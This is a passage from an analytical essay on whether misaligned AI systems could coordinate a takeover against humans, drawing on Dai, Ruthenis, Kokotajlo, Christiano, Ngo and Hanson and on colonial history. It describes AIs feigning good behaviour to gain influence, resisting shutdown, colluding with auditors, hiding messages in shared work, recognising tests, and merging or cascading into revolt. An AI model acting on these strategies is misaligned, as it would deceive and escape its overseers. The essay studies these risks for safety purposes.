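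Different goals make it harder for AIs to agree on how to divide the gains. If two AIs are in exactly the same position, an equal split is an obvious answer that both might reach on their own. If one controls most of the computer chips and the other has the better plan, each can find a principle of fairness that favours it. Nobody has yet found a rule for dividing gains that all rational parties have to accept.

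Even near-identical minds might not act together. In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo asked what would happen if billions of copies of von Neumann's mind were running on servers and decided that they ought to be in charge. The person he was answering doubted that the copies would decide anything collectively, and expected most of them to end up working for whichever humans had created them or worked most closely with them.

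### Merging into one agent

The merger Dai describes in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* can leave both AIs better off than a war. In an example with invented numbers, two AIs hold 200 units of resources between them, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units, so each additional unit adds less value than the last. If a merged agent spends 100 units on each AI's goals, the result is worth 10 to each. A war would destroy 40 percent of the resources and leave the winner with the remaining 120 units. If each AI has an even chance of winning, war is worth half the square root of 120, or about 5.5, to each. A guaranteed 30 units has the same value, so both AIs prefer a merger to war if each gets more than 30.

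The merged agent also needs a rule for dividing the resources. If it maximises the plain sum of the two square roots, it will give each AI's goals 100 units. If it counts one AI's utility twice, it will split the resources 160 to 40, and the AI with 40 will still prefer this to war. If it counts that utility three times, the split becomes 180 to 20, and the AI with 20 is better off fighting. So the AIs still have to bargain over how much weight each one's utility gets.

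Now suppose each AI values every unit equally, so that 100 units are worth 100 to it. War is worth 60 to each, so an even merger, worth 100 to each, is still better for both. But an equally weighted sum comes to 200 however the merged agent divides the resources, so the agent would have no reason to prefer an even split to giving everything to one AI's goals. If the weights differed at all, the AI with the larger weight would get all 200 units. Likewise, if a unit of resources makes two staples but only one paperclip, and the two count equally, the merged agent would make only staples. AIs with goals like these would have to write the split into the agreement or use another rule, such as maximising the product of their gains.

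The AIs also have to carry out the merger without giving either one a chance to cheat. One proposal from the early online discussions is for them to agree on a design, build the new AI where both can watch, transfer their resources to it gradually and then shut down. If each hands over one unit at a time and waits for the other to do the same, an AI that cheats partway through gains at most one unit and loses the rest of the deal. Neither has to prove that it is trustworthy. This helps because, as a sceptic in the same discussion noted, an AI clever enough to prove its good intentions might be clever enough to fake the proof. Shutting down is the hardest step, because either AI might keep a hidden copy of itself running. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AIs of two rival countries build a joint successor of this kind, Consensus-1.

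Hanson hopes that AIs would protect human property because they need law among themselves. If AIs can merge, Dai says, they don't need laws to keep the peace with each other, so humans can't count on sharing those laws. Dai also concludes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with an AI that doesn't. He sees this as a competitive disadvantage for AIs that stay under human control, and therefore as a problem for safety methods that produce them. This limit would also protect humans, since an AI that they can still change is a poor partner in a merger against them.

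### Reading a neural network

Modern AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. A network has no line of code that states its goal, and usually no list of rules for when it cooperates. The FairBot argument applies only when anyone reading a program can see that it will cooperate if it finds a certain proof, and a trained network contains nothing comparable to read. If a network has a utility function, nobody knows where in the numbers to find it.

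The LessWrong discussion that produced the von Neumann example began with someone asking why AIs should coordinate better with each other than with humans, or better than humans do among themselves. They compared AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. They also argued that if similar training gives AIs similar aims, shared biology should give humans even more similar aims, yet humans often fail to cooperate. A commenter on Dai's original post added that an AI that can copy itself anywhere may be harder to punish for breaking a promise than a person with a body. They also thought that AI minds might vary more than human minds and so be less predictable to each other.

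One answer was that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see how much they could gain from coordinating and find a way to do it despite the obstacles. This could well be true of AIs far more capable than humans, but it assumes that AIs' ability to read minds improves faster than their ability to disguise them. Another participant was not confident that AIs around human level would coordinate, but expected vastly superhuman AIs to be better at revealing and testing minds. This participant advised against relying on either outcome.

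Other proposals did not require a readable goal. If two networks can each score a possible outcome, a merged system could add up their scores without anyone understanding how the networks produce them. Dai thought AIs might be able to isolate the part of a network that holds its values, though he accepted that they would probably have to look inside it to agree on fair weights for the scores. If the values turned out to be too entangled with the rest of the network, he expected AIs whose values could be separated to have an advantage because they could merge. But a network might produce one set of scores when asked and act on another, and an AI that knows its scores will determine its share has a reason to exaggerate them.

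An AI could also test a copy of its partner to see what it does. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that decide by simulating each other. They find this more robust than comparing source code, because programs that behave the same way are treated the same even if their code differs. Two programs could go on simulating each other forever, but Oesterheld proposed a fairly simple solution in earlier work. Each program cooperates outright with a small probability, say one time in twenty, and otherwise does whatever its simulated opponent does. The chain of simulations then ends after twenty steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate.

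Testing works only if the copy can't tell a test from the real event. In that case, an AI that cheats one time in twenty has only about a 0.6 percent chance of getting through 100 independent tests, but if it can recognize the tests, it may pass them all and cheat in the real event. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. When each player can change what it does without changing what the other sees, the possible outcomes are the same as if the players couldn't see each other, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A decisive revolt against humans would be difficult to stage convincingly as a test. Handing over a copy is also dangerous, because the partner can search it for inputs that make it obey, as well as for signs that it would cheat.

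The remaining suggestion was for the AIs to build a successor together, with values that are a compromise between theirs. They would then only need to understand the new AI, which they could design to be understood. But they would have to know how to give an AI a chosen goal, and the two AIs are misaligned because their developers didn't know how. Until the AIs solve that problem, neither can be sure that the successor will serve it. Dai expected AIs with simple values to have an advantage here, and a goal such as making paperclips does seem easier to specify than most of what humans care about.

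### Letting a readable program decide

An AI whose network is unreadable could still write a short program, show it to the other AI and let the program make the decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models on the skills this would take. They first gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when they hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they also scrambled nearly all the other names in the code.

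That is good enough for small stakes. But if an AI gains 3 by correctly trusting a program and loses 100 if the program cheats it, it should trust the program only when it is more than 97 percent sure the program won't cheat. The test was also fairly easy, since the models had to work out how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, not how it would treat the models themselves. More recent models would probably score higher.

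Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. Before each revision, the model could read its opponent's previous program. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, relied less on reading the opponent's code, and settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to code, so this result is weak evidence about a revolt that happens only once. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, simulated competition eliminated both the cooperative and the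 deceptive players and left only those told simply to maximise their payoff. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which learning agents that could see each other's workings failed to cooperate.

Other researchers are trying to bring the theory closer to neural networks. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), players choose lists of real numbers, such as a network's weights, instead of programs. A fixed rule turns each player's list into behaviour that can depend on the other player's list. The paper specifies this rule, but two trained networks would have to work it out for themselves.

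A written program binds an AI only if the program controls what the AI has promised. An AI could show its partner a genuine program that gives the partner half the universe, and then take back control of the factories and chips. To prevent this, both AIs would need hardware that neither could override, and as long as humans run the data centres, the AIs would have to set it up unnoticed. Humans may also be able to read a program simple enough for two AIs to trust, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner recommend such programs partly because people can audit them. If AIs had to make their deals through such programs, the main reason in point 34 for leaving humans out would no longer apply.

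## Alliance through ordinary bargaining

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis argues that AIs might be able to unite against humans through ordinary negotiation. They could also do so by reading each other's code or by reasoning alike, which he calls "plausible enough", but he thinks neither is necessary because strong parties that distrust each other already negotiate alliances against weaker ones. His examples are oligarchs who hate one another but jointly exploit a country's poor, and colonisers from enemy nations.

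Ruthenis thinks this happens because the strong can communicate more extensively with each other than with the weak. They meet more often and settle more at each meeting, so each has more chances to protect its interests before the terms are final. The weak party seldom takes part, and the terms gradually leave it out. This can happen even if the strong have no loyalty to each other and no ill will toward the weak party.

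### A tribe between two nations

Ruthenis illustrates this with a pre-industrial tribe whose territory attracts two industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe talks to both and offers to help one of them trap the other, in return for protection and a share of the proceeds.

The offer is reasonable, and the nation leaves to consider it. But before it next meets the tribe, it meets its rival several times. It hints at the offer to score a point in another dispute, which makes the rival suspicious and the trap less likely to work. Eventually both nations understand the scheme, and the rival makes a counter-offer that the tribe couldn't match even if it were present. The two nations then reach an agreement at the tribe's expense.

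The nations also have other business with each other, such as a trade treaty, in which the tribe has nothing to offer. Ruthenis expects humans to have the same problem. Humans might promise an AI two more paperclips for a day's work while it negotiates with other AIs over star systems.

An example with invented numbers shows when the frequency of meetings matters. Suppose the land is worth 100 units. The two nations can divide it peacefully and leave the tribe nothing, or the tribe can help one nation drive out the other. The fighting would destroy 20 units, leaving 80 for the tribe and its ally to share.

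If the nations plan to take 50 each, the tribe can offer the first nation 60 and keep 20. The second nation would then get nothing, so it offers the first 65 and keeps 35. The tribe can then offer the second nation 50. However the three divide the land, some pair can do better by breaking away, so the bargaining never settles by itself. The land goes to whichever pair made the last agreement before time runs out. If the nations meet ten times as often as either meets the tribe, that pair will probably be the nations.

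If the fighting would destroy 60 units, the tribe and one nation would have only 40 to share. Neither nation would give up its 50 for part of that, so their agreement is safe however often the tribe talks to them. Broad channels therefore help the strong most when one of them would otherwise gain by betraying the other.

The example assumes that the nations can take the land from the tribe without losing anything. AIs that run in data centres under human control can't assume that they would lose nothing by revolting.

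### Narrower channels

Ruthenis regards code reading and similar reasoning as extreme cases of a broad communication channel. AIs that could read each other's code could agree on very precise terms, and AIs that reasoned alike could agree without exchanging messages. He thinks something like this will probably happen, but most people find it implausible, so he wants to persuade them with an argument that doesn't depend on it. He admits that this simpler argument may make the danger look like something humans could counteract.

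If AIs have an advantage because they talk to each other more than to humans, the people who run them might be able to reduce it by limiting how much the AIs talk to each other. One commenter under the post described how large software services often work. The AI receives a request with only the necessary details, answers it and loses all memory of it. It might assess a treatment plan for a patient in intensive care and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. The commenter argued that this would make a conspiracy much harder, without claiming that it was foolproof.

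This would suit short, separate requests better than long projects, where an AI needs a record of what it has already done. AIs that work on a project together also need to see each other's work, and Ruthenis expects them to hide messages in it, such as in slightly odd phrasing or unusual coding habits. Humans could reward another AI for reporting such messages, but Ruthenis asks how they would make sure that the first message it reads doesn't persuade it to turn against them.

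Broader channels help AIs agree on terms, but they don't give either AI a reason to keep its word. Ruthenis addresses this only in a footnote, where he says that humans sometimes manage to cooperate through international treaties and that superintelligences surely would too. Treaties often hold because each side could retaliate if the other broke them. To have the same assurance, each AI would need to come out of the takeover with enough power to punish cheating. Some people who expect AIs to collude think the AIs would plan for this rather than rely on promises. Such a plan would be hard to arrange in secret because it involves control of factories and chips as well as communication between the AIs.

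### Kokotajlo's comparison with empires

Four years before Ruthenis's post, Kokotajlo compared AIs to colonial powers in a comment on Dai's 2019 post about AI coordination. He quoted his comment in 2022 in a discussion of Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*.

The comment begins with a tiger that kills a child. The tiger can't understand why a whole band of hunter-gatherers then takes great risks to attack it when the child is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who raid a village are just as surprised when thousands of farmers pay for an army to punish them. Colonised peoples saw Europeans fight each other constantly and yet divide up much of the world more or less peacefully.

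Kokotajlo imagines a Native American follower of Hanson who expects his tribe to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans. Kokotajlo says this man would have been "disastrously wrong", and he expects AIs to behave as the Europeans did. They might compete furiously or even fight each other, but any deal they reached would still leave humans out.

This is a weaker prediction than Yudkowsky's, in which the AIs can behave as a single agent. Another reader pointed out that the groups in the comment could all unite against less organised ones but could not make peace among themselves, perhaps because better-organised groups face harder problems in a more complicated world. Kokotajlo wondered in reply whether the remaining conflicts at least become more peaceful. A war between AIs might consist mostly of manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking, and the loser might surrender quickly and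 keep some influence. He was much less confident of this than of his original comparison.

In the 2022 discussion, he argued that an alliance of all the AIs against humans would be a natural Schelling point, an option that people or AIs settle on because it stands out. He compared it with an alliance of humans and all but one of the AIs, whose members would have to choose another victim after defeating the excluded AI. As the AIs grew stronger, humans would become less useful as allies, so the AIs would eventually turn on them. He expected each group of AIs to have human supporters at first, probably won over with false promises, and to dispose of them once the groups had settled their conflict.

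The argument depends on how far ahead the AIs look. If a weak AI expects to be the next victim after the humans, it has a reason to keep humans in the alliance. The split between AIs and humans also may not be the most obvious one, since AIs that worked for rival governments might find the split between countries just as natural.

A participant asked for something to read on why AIs would coordinate better than humans. Kokotajlo knew of no single text with all the arguments, so he listed four.

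- Humans are not close to the best possible level of coordination, so AIs will eventually surpass them at it, as at most other things.
- AIs may have methods that humans lack, such as reading source code.
- The ability to coordinate has risen over history, and he expects the trend to continue with AI.
- Even AIs that were only somewhat smarter and more rational than humans could probably do it, because humans have already carried out successful coups and uprisings.

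The first two leave open whether AIs would reach that level before or after humans had lost the power to stop a revolt. The third treats AIs as the next stage in a history of institutions that took people centuries to build. The last is the most relevant to ordinary bargaining because it needs no new technology. It shows that a coup is possible among agents at about human level, but coups also fail, sometimes because a plotter reveals the plan. Kokotajlo accepted that developers might be able to prevent coordination by training AIs to be bad at it or rewarding them for betraying each other, but he didn't expect this to happen by default.

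A sceptic in the same discussion found it plausible that AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had compared humans to horses, which lost out to people partly because they couldn't coordinate. The sceptic replied that horses didn't build humans, or start each human off serving a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island at the technological level of ancient Greece. European explorers find it in 1500. High cliffs surround the island, so nobody can land without permission, and the Atlanteans' religion forbids them to learn foreign languages or understand European ideas. They buy European goods and bring in more and more European slaves, servants and craftsmen. By 1800, the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it highly implausible that the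 Atlanteans would still be in control.

The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks humans would be safe if AI systems started gradually and in a position of service. It is much less useful for answering the sceptic's question about a coalition, because the Europeans in it are one side from the beginning.

### What rival colonisers did

A commenter on Ruthenis's post thought he had the history wrong. The commenter said that colonisers raced each other to take over the world and hardly cooperated, while various tribes took one side or the other. Well-known cases support both Ruthenis and the commenter.

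The Berlin Conference supports Ruthenis's argument. Fourteen states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, met from November 1884 to February 1885 to agree on rules for trade and for new claims in Africa. No African ruler took part. The conference drew few borders, and the European powers settled most of them later in treaties with each other. By 1914, Europeans ruled almost all of Africa.

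The European states that colonized Africa rarely fought side by side. For the most part, they agreed on where each could conquer without interference from the others. AIs would need less trust for such an agreement than for a joint attack, because each could quickly see if another had broken it. The peace between the European states didn't have to last forever either. Several of those that had met at the Berlin Conference fought each other in the First World War, partly in Africa, but by then most Africans had already lost their independence.

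The Eight-Nation Alliance of 1900 is closer to a joint revolt. Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Russia, Japan and the United States sent troops to China, where imperial soldiers and an anti-foreign movement known as the Boxers were besieging the foreign legations in Beijing. The allies took the city and in 1901 made China agree to pay 450 million taels of silver. But they shared an emergency, since their own diplomats were in danger, and they didn't stay united. Russia and Japan were at war over Manchuria and Korea by 1904. China also kept its own government, partly because none of the powers wanted the others to take too much.

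The critic's description fits North America better. Britain and France fought a series of wars there until 1763, and both wanted indigenous allies. The Iroquois made peace with the French in 1701 but kept their ties with the British, and for decades each empire had a reason to treat them well. When France lost and withdrew, the British commander Jeffery Amherst cut back the customary gifts to indigenous nations, and many of those around the Great Lakes went to war with Britain. They could no longer play one empire off against the other. Kokotajlo's argument about the next victim implies that humans would lose their bargaining power in the same way once one group of AIs has won.

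Ethiopia did better. Its emperor, Menelik II, obtained modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. But he had a large army of his own, and European suppliers were willing to sell him weapons that his soldiers could learn to use. Humans might have neither advantage against superintelligences.

### Cortés and his allies

The conquest of Mexico complicates both accounts. Kokotajlo, who warns that he is not a historian, describes it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. He later fought a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which the governor had sent to arrest him, and took the survivors into his army. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, many of them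 from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs.

The Spanish were a small group that exploited divisions in a much larger one while also fighting each other. A commenter discussing the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* cited the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to make the point that indigenous peoples who were hostile to each other were also looking for allies. To the Tlaxcalans, the Spanish were useful outside allies.

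Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look less like a war between humans and robots than like a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, and that the advisers would end up in charge. He says the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. The commenter noted that the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status after the conquest, so they may still have done better than their neighbours. If AIs took power with human allies and then betrayed them, the exclusion premise would be false during the takeover and true afterwards.

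Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to exploit the Spaniards' quarrels in the same way. He thinks the conquistadors' diplomatic skill was part of the reason, and supposes that they "were united in the ways that mattered", but doesn't say what those ways were. Cortés may have needed very little unity among the Spaniards, since he defeated his Spanish rivals and recruited them.

The broken treaties are also relevant to an objection to the idea that AIs would fight humans at all. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that war is usually more wasteful and riskier than trade for rational parties that can negotiate, even if their goals differ completely. But a compromise has to hold when the balance of power changes. The Spanish became much stronger in Mexico within a few years, and AIs might gain power faster.

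### How far the comparison goes

Ruthenis didn't defend his history in detail when the critic challenged it, but asked how often the colonised ended up better off, especially when they tried to play both sides. The critic agreed that they generally didn't end up better off, but said that outcomes varied greatly and that the choice of ally probably mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot, although the United States still drove most of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s.

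The critic had said that the colonisers didn't cooperate much. Ruthenis's reply, that the colonised lost anyway, doesn't address that point. Both can be true, and together they suggest that humans could lose to AIs that never unite. Colonial history is therefore better evidence that rivalry among stronger groups seldom protects weaker ones than that AIs would act together.

Several differences limit the comparison between European governments and AIs. The governments were all run by humans, who wanted similar things, such as land and trade, which they could divide on a map. They also had embassies and centuries of experience with treaties. AIs with unrelated goals might have less in common, although those that learned from the same human texts would at least share languages and ideas about bargaining.

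The colonisers also had home countries that no African or American army could threaten. If an expedition failed, the survivors could retreat and the government could send another. AIs begin inside the society they would be trying to overthrow, on machines that people can switch off, and a failed revolt might be their last. This gives them more reason to be cautious than Cortés had. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* notes that the comparison may also assume that some AIs foresee losing ground to others. Such an AI might revolt anyway, because its chances would be worse later.

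The comparison could understate the danger in one respect, the speed of negotiation. Envoys from two empires could negotiate only somewhat faster with each other than with an African king, but AIs might exchange thousands of proposals in the time a human committee takes to read one.

### A coalition around human interests

The critic mainly objected that Ruthenis had assumed all the AIs would be completely misaligned, which the critic considered quite unlikely. The critic argued that some might be partly aligned, caring about human interests to some extent, and that these AIs would naturally form a coalition around that shared concern. The misaligned AIs might form a second coalition in response, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War, but they would do so out of necessity, and their coalition would probably break up if it won. Ruthenis accepted that he hadn't addressed the best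 argument of this type, though he thought many people held the one he had attacked.

A simple model shows why partly aligned AIs might agree to promote human interests. Suppose there are n AIs, and each gives a weight of w to human interests and 1 − w to a project of its own that no other AI cares about. If they divide 100 units of resources equally among their own projects, the result is worth 100(1 − w)/n to each AI. If they use everything for human interests, the result is worth 100w to each. The second option is better for all of them when w exceeds 1/(n + 1). This threshold falls as the number of AIs grows, from a third with two AIs to about 9 percent with ten.

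The same reasoning applies to anything else the AIs have in common. If similar training made all ten care twice as much about people appearing satisfied as about people's real interests, they would agree to make people appear satisfied instead.

It also assumes that a takeover needs all ten AIs. Suppose two of them could take everything, and each gave human interests a weight of 10 percent. Spending everything on humans would be worth 10 to each AI, while splitting it between their own projects would be worth 45. Either could also get 45 by splitting it with a partner that cared nothing for humans, so this degree of partial alignment would protect people only if small groups of AIs couldn't take over.

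## Christiano: many systems failing together without a pact

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the FairBot paper, describes a catastrophe in which many AI systems deployed across the economy stop obeying humans at about the same time, without any agreement between them. Each system stops because obeying no longer benefits it.

Christiano thinks this scenario is more realistic than the usual picture of one malicious AI that surprises its creators and soon overpowers everyone. He assumes that AI progress is gradual enough for companies and governments to use AI widely before anything goes badly wrong. If progress were much faster, he says, he would expect something closer to the usual picture.

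### Why training might produce influence-seekers

Training tries many small changes to a system and keeps those that score well. Suppose these changes produce a system that wants influence for its own purposes. If it understands its situation, it will do its job well to gain influence, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. It will therefore score as well as a system that simply wants to do the job, so developers can't tell the two apart by their scores.

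Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seekers could be common. But training modifies systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

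One commenter objected that if good performance were the best route to influence, an AI in a boat-racing game should have finished the race to fool its developers into leaving it switched on. Instead, it had gone round collecting power-ups. Christiano replied that he was more worried about influence-seeking emerging within a system through selection during training than about an AI working out that influence would serve its assigned goal. The boat-racing AI also had no concept of developers who might switch it off, although the commenter doubted that this mattered.

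Christiano argues that influence-seekers would be hard to remove. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get power. To detect the pretence, an overseer must in some way understand more than the system that is pretending. Once AIs can outthink humans, people will need other AIs to detect it, and training may turn those into influence-seekers too. This argument against using AIs to check one another doesn't require the checker to make a deal with the system it checks.

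### How the failure spreads

At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. A few fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to shut it down. People learn to prevent small failures like these, but if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to pay for a more expensive solution.

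In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if a large number failed together. Influence after a catastrophe may then be worth more to the systems than continued good behaviour. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock, which makes the disturbance worse and causes more systems to fail. Frightened people also make mistakes. Afterwards, humans face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of.

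In the story, some systems defect because they see an opportunity, and others break because conditions no longer resemble those they were trained for. A power grid controller that malfunctions in a war isn't acting against anyone, but its failure may give other systems an opportunity to defect.

The systems that see an opportunity take correlated action, because each decides for itself that it would gain by defecting now. They don't have to trust each other's promises, and they hold no negotiations that humans could discover. This makes the third and fourth premises of the solidarity claim much easier to meet, since the AIs only have to act at the same time. The second premise is as demanding as before, because each system must still expect to gain.

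### Ten systems with different thresholds

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar crowd doesn't. The model can also be applied to automated systems. Suppose there are ten systems, and each defects once a certain number of others, its threshold, have defected. A system with a threshold of 0 defects as soon as the shock arrives.

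| Thresholds of the ten systems | What the shock does | Systems that end up defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Sets off the first system | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Sets off the first system | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Sets off the first system and breaks the last | 10 |

In the first row, each defection is just enough to set off the next. In the second row, one system has a threshold of 4 instead of 3, so the defections stop at three. In the third row, the shock also breaks the most reliable system, which adds the fourth failure needed to set off the rest. Someone who studied the ten systems one at a time would find the first two groups almost identical.

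The thresholds can come from ordinary self-interest. Suppose a system gets 10 units by staying in line. If k systems revolt, counting itself, they succeed with probability k/10, and each gets 40 units if they succeed and nothing if they fail. Revolting is worth 4k units on average, which is more than 10 once k reaches 3, so the system waits until two others have revolted. If it got 30 units by staying in line, it would wait for seven others. Humans can raise the thresholds by offering AIs more for staying in line, as long as the AIs expect humans to be able to deliver it after the shock.

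Systems trained in similar ways might have similar thresholds. If all ten had a threshold of 2, a single failure would never spread, and people might reasonably conclude that the arrangement was safe. But two failures at once would set off the other eight. This fits Christiano's warning that there may be no medium-sized failure to learn from.

The systems might not wait for the first defections. If each believes that the other nine are about to revolt, joining is worth 40 units to it and continuing to obey is worth 10. A crisis that every system can see, and that every system knows the others can see, could produce that belief without any messages. But each system would then have to guess the others' thresholds, and a wrong guess could be fatal, whereas in the chain version it only has to watch what the others do.

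### Whether the AIs would hold each other back

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the cascade in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He expected the most influential systems to police each other and make catastrophes less likely, because they also have the most to lose from one. He added that humanity might already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once. He argued that this doesn't make such a failure very likely, unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate and to bind each other even after the coups.

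Dai thought such a failure could happen without especially strong coordination. He pointed to China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders became warlords at around the same time. He suggested that today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, refrain from coups because they don't see how a coup would get them anything they'd prefer to the power they already have. AIs might see more to gain, since they could seize human property or prevent humans from taking back control. Humans might also give them more power to deal with the emergency.

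The warlords' example supports Dai's point about how a collapse can begin, but the warlords then fought each other for years. An AI that foresaw similar wars would be slower to join a revolt. If fighting among the winners destroyed half their gains, the system that gets 10 units for staying in line would wait for five others to defect instead of two.

Ngo answered that the key issue was whether a group of AIs that could cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each AI had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai asked whether AIs would eventually reach that level if nobody solved alignment. Ngo said they probably would, but that he was pretty uncertain. He said the answer depended partly on how many powerful systems were mostly aligned and whether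 the influence-seekers were willing to gamble.

Ngo later reread the post and found the cascade too vaguely described to know what the systems would be doing. He asked how well the AIs would have to cooperate to stop humans from targeting them individually, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. The threshold model has the same gap. If humans could shut down each defector before the next system reacted, the cascade in the first row of the table would stop after one system. So even without a pact, the AIs would need either to act faster than humans respond or to protect one another from that response.

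Systems that fail for their own reasons may also fail in only some places. The AI risk writer Carl Shulman imagined AIs taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control. AI-controlled and human-controlled states might then coexist.

### Hanson on agents and their employers

Hanson replied to Christiano's story in April 2019 with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He thought the story conflicted with what economists know about agents, people paid to act on an employer's behalf. Agents can earn extra income, called agency rents, because the employer can't see everything they know and do. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) describes these rents as a measure of what this problem costs the employer.

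Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If you lose 10 units to rents and mistakes when agents produce 100, you might lose 100 when they produce 1,000, and you are still far better off. Christiano's argument requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up worse off than if they had never used AI. Hanson knows of nothing in the literature to support that. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and therefore as smart as agents can be, and typically find modest losses.

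Christiano asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help to run a kingdom. He thinks it's far from obvious that more capable helpers would leave the child worse off on average, and he suspects they would leave the child better off.

Edward V became king of England at twelve, in 1483. The uncle who was supposed to protect the kingdom for him took the throne within three months, and the boy disappeared. Louis XIV, by contrast, inherited the French throne at four and reigned for 72 years. How clever the people around each king were probably mattered less than whether anyone could stop them from taking the crown. Standard models of agents mostly leave this out, because they assume that the agent can shirk or hide information but can't overthrow the court that enforces the contract. In a 2019 reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too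 if*, Stuart Armstrong makes the related argument that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AIs, and that this is a very different question from Hanson's economic one.

Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage. One is that the agents can easily coordinate, so by his own account AIs that coordinated well would be worse agents, even if intelligence alone did no harm. Agents also cause more trouble when other agents can't see what they know and do, and when they are hard to replace. These two conditions are somewhat reassuring, because an employer with many similar AIs that can observe each other's work should have an easier time, at least until the similarity leads them all to fail at once.

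### Auditors with the same reason to look away

Christiano published a second story in 2021, in which people have AIs audit one another. He warned that in this story alignment is somewhat harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each.

In Christiano's scenario, AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons, and people increasingly judge them by results. Early on, some of the systems cheat. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and together they produce an excellent quarterly report that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications that would reveal the loss. People respond by penalising any audit that later proves false, auditing the auditors and adding hundreds of cameras.

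These measures work for a while. But machines come to build the factories, cameras and communications, and humans no longer understand what any of them are for. Humans can find out whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI. People can train auditors to be sceptical, but the sceptical auditors always report a danger they can't demonstrate, while the others always report that all is well. In the end, AIs corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and replace their own training data with reports that everything is perfect. They stop or kill any humans who try to interfere.

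In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives similar reasons why humans might lose track. There could be a great many AIs, and they could think very quickly and know far more than any human about their fields. People now have to understand a field fairly well before they can put an AI to work in it, but AIs may take over that task too.

The factory and its auditors collude in the ordinary sense, because they secretly cooperate to deceive the people who rely on the audit. The story's ending is harder to classify as collusion. Every system's goal is for the records to look good, and false records can achieve that for all of them at once. The systems may have nothing to negotiate because none of them has to give anything up, whereas the designer in Yudkowsky's example has to give up half the universe to win over the checker.

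Auditors could fail together without any contact if they have the same incentives. Suppose an auditor gets 1 unit for approving a report and loses 10 if humans later discover that it was false. It gets 5 for exposing a fraud, if humans can confirm the fraud. When humans can discover or confirm half of all frauds, approving a false report is worth −4 on average and exposing it is worth 2.5, so the auditor exposes it. When they can discover or confirm only one in a hundred, approving is worth 0.9 and exposing is worth 0.05. Every auditor with these incentives will then approve the report, including those that have never dealt with the factory. Humans could make exposing the fraud the better choice by raising the reward above 90, but this won't work if they can't confirm any frauds, because the auditors would never receive the reward.

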